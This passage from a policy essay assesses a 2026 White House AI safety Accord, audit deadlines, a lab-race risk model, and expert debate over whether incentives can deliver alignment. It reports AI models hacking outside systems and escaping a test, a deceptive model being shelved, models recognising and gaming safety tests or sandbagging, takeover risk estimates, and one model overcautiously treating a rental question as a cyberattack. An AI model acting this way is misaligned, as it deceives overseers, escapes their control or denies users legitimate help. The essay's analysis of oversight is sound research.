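4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It makes sure that the company acts on them.

The board committee could help when executives ignore safety warnings, a problem that more research would not solve. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If such warnings go to independent directors as well as managers, the company is more likely to act on what its safety staff have already found.

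The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open whether the measures will be written into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". In October the administration's AI task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the Accord does not provide for fines against companies that ignore the task force.

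The Accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Area | What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Set up its own staff team to watch over its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Engage one | 31 December 2026 |
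| Technical safety controls | Announce a timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Put minimum standards into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Board oversight | Try to have independent directors meet and check progress | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor doesn't have to finish by any set date. None of the commitments sets a budget or staffing level.

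The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has a different group of supporters. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Google, Meta and the US government did not join. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, which could help researchers at one lab learn from another's accident. Unlike the White House's December commitments, the Paris Call has no deadlines.

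### Why Gan expects the race to continue

The Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model of three competing labs, because it has no provisions on speed. A faster lab still has the same advantage over its rivals, so all three keep putting half of their computing power into capability research. A law that made the four layers compulsory would not change that choice either.

Audits can still reduce the danger by leading labs to raise their safety share. They might also make existing research more productive, for example by showing a lab which of its safeguards fail. Gan's results for different speeds of safety learning suggest how much that could lower the risk of catastrophe:

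| Speed of safety learning | Risk if labs do not change speed | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the main case | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| Main case | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

When learning speeds up, the race also becomes faster, which cancels between about a quarter and a third of the improvement. Even with the faster race, doubling the speed of learning lowers the risk by 31 percentage points. The Accord could therefore make AI considerably safer even if it does not slow the race, as Gan predicts, provided that its audits improve research. The model assumes this improvement and does not estimate how well audits work.

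In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so audits could affect speed if they exposed that progress. But the Accord does not require anyone to publish audit results. If the findings go only to the company's own board, its rivals learn nothing from them about how fast the company is moving.

### When compliance leads to research

Compliance work shows that a company has met a rule, usually by applying existing methods and recording the results, while research produces new knowledge. For example, running a standard test of whether a model will explain how to grow a virus is compliance work, but working out how to test a model that behaves better when it recognises a test is research.

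The case for audits is that they will create customers for safety research. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models also exploit loopholes in tests more often than before. Auditors need better methods to judge whether a lab's controls work on such models, and they can charge several labs for using those methods. Auditors also see failures that a lab would otherwise keep to itself, and some of the people they train may later become researchers.

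Audits encourage investment in safety research only if a bad result has consequences. Under the Accord, a company hires its own auditor, doesn't have to publish the findings and faces no penalty for a bad result, so it could hire an auditor who runs last year's tests.

Rules can also require audits before anyone is ready to do them well. In a review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's requirements for severe-risk tests and outside audits depend on "unstated prerequisites". An auditor might need an agreed definition of acceptable risk and enough access to the model to measure that risk. Audits become more useful if a government funds the research behind these prerequisites, and without that funding auditors will probably check whatever is easiest to measure.

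It is too early to see an effect on hiring or spending. The companies agreed to the deadlines in early December, which left about four weeks to hire an auditor and favours existing evaluators and methods. Some of this work came before the Accord, such as METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's models in the summer. The Accord may add more at SpaceX, since xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer ratings. A new safety team will be weak evidence of extra effort unless the company explains whether it hired its members or moved them from research.

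### When compliance replaces research

Experienced staff are scarce, so new auditing jobs could take people away from research. Suppose each of the six companies forms an internal team of ten, and its outside auditor needs another ten. Those 120 jobs would equal a fifth of the roughly 600 technical safety workers in the 2025 count. Security engineers or accountants could fill many of them. But judging whether a model is hiding its abilities takes much the same skills as researching how models do so, and auditors with deadlines may pay more than universities.

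Computing power can move in the same way. Suppose compliance took over three-quarters of the computing power that the labs in Gan's model use for safety research, and that this work taught them nothing. Research would be left with 1.25% of each lab's computing power instead of 5%. By Gan's formula, the speed of learning would fall to

0.5 + 0.5 × √(1.25/5) = 0.75

of its usual level. As the top row of the table shows, the risk would then rise from 75% to about 89%. Part of the increase comes from labs speeding up, because waiting would teach them too little to be worth the delay.

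This case is deliberately harsh. Real compliance work includes monitoring, which can also help researchers, and labs could take the computing power from customers instead of research. But none of the rules requires them to do so, and a lab that moved its researchers onto audits could truthfully report that it had spent more on safety. Regulators could reveal this shift by asking companies to report compliance and research spending separately.

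## Whether strong incentives would be sufficient for alignment

Even if AI companies had all the money they could use for safety research, and lost money whenever they neglected it, the research could fail and their AI systems might still not do what people intend. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, and about whether developers will get a second chance after a serious mistake.

### From funding to alignment

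For money to produce an aligned AI system, five things have to happen:

1. Researchers do the work.
2. The work addresses the hardest problems, such as how to check an AI system whose reasoning people cannot follow.
3. It succeeds before companies build systems that depend on the answer.
4. Companies use the results.
5. If something still goes wrong, somebody notices while people can correct it.

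Incentives most directly affect how much research gets done and whether companies use it. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) imagines a solution to alignment that needs 10% more computing power for training, and doubts that all companies would adopt it. A large enough fine could persuade the rest to adopt it, but a fine could not make a method work if the research idea behind it were wrong.

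Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of the first four steps are 90%, 60%, 50% and 75%. Multiplying these gives one attempt at alignment about a 20% chance of working. If strong incentives guarantee that the research happens and that companies use it, and raise the chance that it addresses the hardest problems to 80%, the attempt has a 40% chance. To raise that above 50%, incentives would also have to improve the odds that the research succeeds in time.

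The fifth step determines whether there is another attempt. Let q be the chance that one attempt works, and r the chance that people survive a failed attempt, find the cause and try again. The overall chance of success, P, is then

P = q + (1 − q) × r × P, which gives P = q / (1 − (1 − q) × r).

| Chance of recovering from a failure (r) | Weak incentives (q = 20%) | Strong incentives (q = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
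| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 57% |
| 90% | 71% | 87% |

Weak incentives with a 90% chance of recovery do better than strong incentives with no chance of recovery. The formula allows any number of attempts at the same odds, so it overestimates the chance of success if AI is improving quickly and each attempt is harder than the last.

### Why developers might fix problems as they appear

Optimists think the chance of recovery is high. In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" guess in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. The guess assumed no extra effort from longtermists, who give special weight to the distant future, and did not account for other researchers' opinions.

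Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He also expected researchers to find the cause of each failure instead of hiding the symptom. He cited the large amount of fairness research that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to because the benefits outweighed the harm.

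On this view, developers already had most of the incentive they needed, partly because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. But the fairness example is less encouraging than it was in 2019. Desai and colleagues found that scores on a bias test that companies often report correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, so even a lot of research on a problem does not guarantee a good way to tell whether it has been solved.

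Another of Shah's predictions has held up better. He thought that if AI did cause extinction, the process would almost certainly involve deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had seen such deception in weaker systems first. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly a more deceptive model, fits this prediction.

Shah now leads Google DeepMind's work on the alignment and safety of very advanced AI. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he still knew of no convincing argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He considers such misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, and still expects developers to see many of the problems in advance.

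But he considers the good behaviour of current models weak evidence. He originally worried about systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, and he thinks current models do not yet pose that problem. Safety methods developed on weaker systems will also have to keep working once AI becomes powerful enough to take over. A misaligned system able to detect when it had reached that point could behave well until then.

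The way companies build language models has also given optimists an argument. It was once unclear how anyone would teach an AI system human values. Developers now start by training a model on vast amounts of human writing, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a researcher, Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that such models understand human values "fairly innately". This makes it easier to tell a model what people want, but a model could understand what they want without acting on it, or could use that understanding to deceive them.

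Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. An AI system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. Meanwhile, people could control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on its access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that safety depends mainly on aligning the model itself.

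The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this argument, because the models escaped from a test inside OpenAI, where slow adoption by customers offered no protection. It also partly supports the argument, because the damage was limited and OpenAI first responded with ordinary computer security measures.

### Why there might be no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think there is almost no chance of recovering from the failures that matter most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare alignment to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they cannot repair the probe if it breaks in space. Similarly, researchers can practise on weak AI systems, but the first real test of their methods comes with a system able to kill everyone.

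Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers know enough to spend the money well, and compare the present state of alignment to alchemy. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that paying brilliant people from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. If this is right, stronger incentives would produce more research without making success much more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

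Shah accepts that Yudkowsky's arguments make misaligned goals plausible, but does not see how the arguments make such goals extremely likely. One of Shah's reasons is that developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that might last a week, or a month at most. A model could learn to cheat to score well within that time, but Shah considers this very different from learning a goal that takes years and requires taking over the world.

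Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this was "a completely wrong argument". In his view, Shah confuses the length of a plan with the length of each step. A model could spend a week writing a plan that takes several years, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. Short training tasks therefore might not prevent a model from carrying out a long plan, though Irving says it is unclear whether a model would choose to.

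Irving worries most about a sudden change in behaviour when AI passes human ability, because all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems. He saw a small version of this at DeepMind in about 2022. His team's chatbot, Sparrow, was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

More capable models may carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably. Irving accepts this is possible, but notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable recently treated his question about a rental contract as a cyberattack. He remembers discussing the same disagreement with Dario Amodei in about 2018, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained to behave well to keep doing so as developers made it larger.

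### How hard the problem is

How much incentives help depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial to impossible. The steps in between are the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers can improve it by trial and error, and a company that loses money from each failure will probably keep improving it. If it is like Apollo, a very large and well-organised effort might succeed. If it is like P versus NP, researchers may need an idea that nobody has had, and more funding might not produce one in time.

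In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic uses Olah's scale to explain why he is very worried about future models, though he thinks most current ones are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably take the considered values of one older Claude model over those of a typical person.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, applies the same reasoning to a single company. Anthropic could probably achieve safety if that mainly takes excellent operations and people who care about it. But if the problems go well beyond what its methods can solve, the outlook is grim whichever company is in the lead.

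### Rewards for results that look good

Strong incentives can make it harder to judge progress, because they reward people for whatever a funder or regulator can observe. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warns about this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests.

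Suppose researchers propose 100 alignment methods, of which ten really work. A test approves 90% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. It therefore approves nine good methods and 18 bad ones, so a third of the approved methods work. Now suppose larger rewards bring in 400 proposals, but good ideas are scarce and only 20 work. The test approves 18 good methods and 76 bad ones, and the share that works falls to 19%. The money has doubled the number of good methods and made it more likely that a company will pick a bad one. (All these numbers are inventions.)

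Better tests would help, but an experiment that Irving describes shows how hard they can be to design. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had two people debate physics problems, one honestly and one dishonestly, in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes's team found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and quickly changed the rules to prevent each one, but then got stuck on another. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, which did not persuade the judge.

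Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem, which researchers call obfuscated arguments. It matters for AI because companies plan to have models help supervise other models. The experiment also bears on Shah's argument, since the researchers saw a problem early and worked hard to fix it. Their approach worked several times before it failed.

Incentives can also reward a method that researchers later reject. Shah recalls that a few years ago many people wanted to include more alignment research in training data so that models could help with that research. Now researchers would rather remove it, because a model that reads about malicious AI may imitate what it reads, and one that reads about planned safeguards may learn how to avoid them. A law or grant that required including the research would have made things worse.

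For this reason Shah dislikes firm promises to take particular safety measures. He also thinks companies will abandon such promises when they become inconvenient. He prefers outside evaluators who spend a long time studying a company and can change what they look for. He also likes AI Lab Watch, a detailed safety scorecard run by one person, and thinks companies might compete for a good rating if they came to accept the scorecard as fair.

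### Leaving the research to AI

All the major AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 interview with Cotra. If this works, funding could become far more effective, because a lab that cannot find another 100 experienced researchers could instead buy computing power and run thousands of copies of an AI system.

Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees better training as a partial answer. Correcting models that cheat and improving the systems that grade their work should help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving AI.

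The founders of Resolution share part of this hope. They headed one section of their announcement "Alignment is not on track", but in the text below they more cautiously call this "unclear". That doubt is why Resolution is betting on mathematical theory and automated research.

Two developments made the founders think this might be feasible. Coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025, so they can now run experiments. AI systems also began to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Irving explained to Reed that theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate because models can propose a conjecture, look for counterexamples and check a proof.

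Resolution also proposes using theory and experiments to check each other. Suppose an experiment and a mathematical argument each let through 20% of bad ideas. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% get past both. The benefit is smaller if both rely on the same false assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

However, a proof checker cannot show which theorems are worth proving. Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, according to Resolution, and AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. In alignment, a correct proof about the wrong definition could give people false confidence.

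The plan also depends on doing things in the right order. Irving points out that weaker models have to help supervise stronger ones, because developers don't already have a perfectly aligned superintelligence to supervise the training of all the models before it. Resolution argues that AI that can match human abilities can do alignment research, but may become misaligned first. A misaligned system might do poor work on purpose, or leave out the result that would expose it.

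Automation should therefore help most with problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

### The evidence of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes one of the most detailed arguments from any company that its models are safe. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger.

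Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

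The review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning matters more for the future than their conclusion, because safety that depends on models being unable to do much harm disappears as the models improve, which may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risks from AI doing AI research were low for the models of mid-July, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this ability.

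Some of the year's evidence supports Shah. The failures at OpenAI were small enough to learn from, and the company spent a lot of money and effort on its response. Other evidence favours the pessimists. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but the tests resumed, and another model gained internet access in September. Shah said in 2019 that case studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind. These cases suggest that developers fix the causes of serious failures, but sometimes only after a second or third warning.

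Passing safety tests is weaker evidence that a model is aligned than it seems, because a misaligned model may recognise the tests and pass them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If it usually recognises the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

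Optimists would have a stronger case if researchers predicted how a new model would misbehave, corrected the cause, and found that the correction still worked in much more capable models. Solving a problem that earlier researchers got stuck on, such as obfuscated arguments, would also strengthen their case. Pessimists would have a stronger case if well-funded teams kept failing at such problems, or if a model turned out to have concealed an ability through several rounds of testing. Several more years without a disaster would not show which side is right, because both expect weak systems to do limited harm.

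### Who acts on a warning

Noticing a failure helps only if someone can make the company respond. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and said that Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, and it has disclosed that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

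METR's October review publicly criticised Anthropic, which partly answers the concern about independence. It doesn't answer the concern about authority, because Anthropic could carry on as before despite the criticism.

### Incentives with a limit on speed

Some people take a position between the optimists' and Yudkowsky's, holding that incentives are necessary but that developers also need to slow down. Ruthenis wrote in 2022 that fully changing the AI industry's priorities might be enough for humanity to survive. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that this would only give people more time. He argued that somebody would still have to solve the technical problems, and that computing power would keep getting cheaper until a person outside the industry could build a dangerous system. Ruthenis agreed that the technical work would remain, but said that an industry that took safety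 seriously could be expected to do it.

Many people in the industry now want more time. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Irving said the right moment to slow down is "now". He thinks it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

Christiano told Patel that, at the current pace, there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise a lab that saw its AI going wrong might be unable to stop, because China could steal the technology and continue.

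A limit on the speed of AI development gives researchers more time to succeed before the next generation of AI arrives and companies more time to notice a failure, which incentives alone cannot do. In Gan's race model, a strict limit on all competitors reduced the risk far more than a larger safety budget did.

The strongest objection to slowing down is that it also delays some of the evidence researchers need. Irving says that when current models debate each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a few exchanges, so nobody can yet test how debate works between highly skilled AI systems. Automated alignment research also needs capable models. A long pause might leave researchers studying systems that don't have the problems they are trying to solve, while computing power gets cheaper and makes the eventual jump in capabilities larger.

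This reply is stronger against a long halt than against a slower pace. Researchers can work on mathematical theory without a more powerful model, and can design small experiments that imitate a problem they expect later. With the models it already has, Anthropic could also improve the monitoring that Jurkovic and colleagues criticised. But if nobody does this work during a pause, the pause only postpones the danger.

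Developers would also need a rule for when to speed up again. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so a promise to continue "once it is safe" would leave the decision to each company's judgement. Outsiders could check Christiano's condition more easily, by trying to steal a lab's models. A lab that withstood these attempts would have shown that it was in a position to stop, but it would still have to find out whether its AI was aligned.
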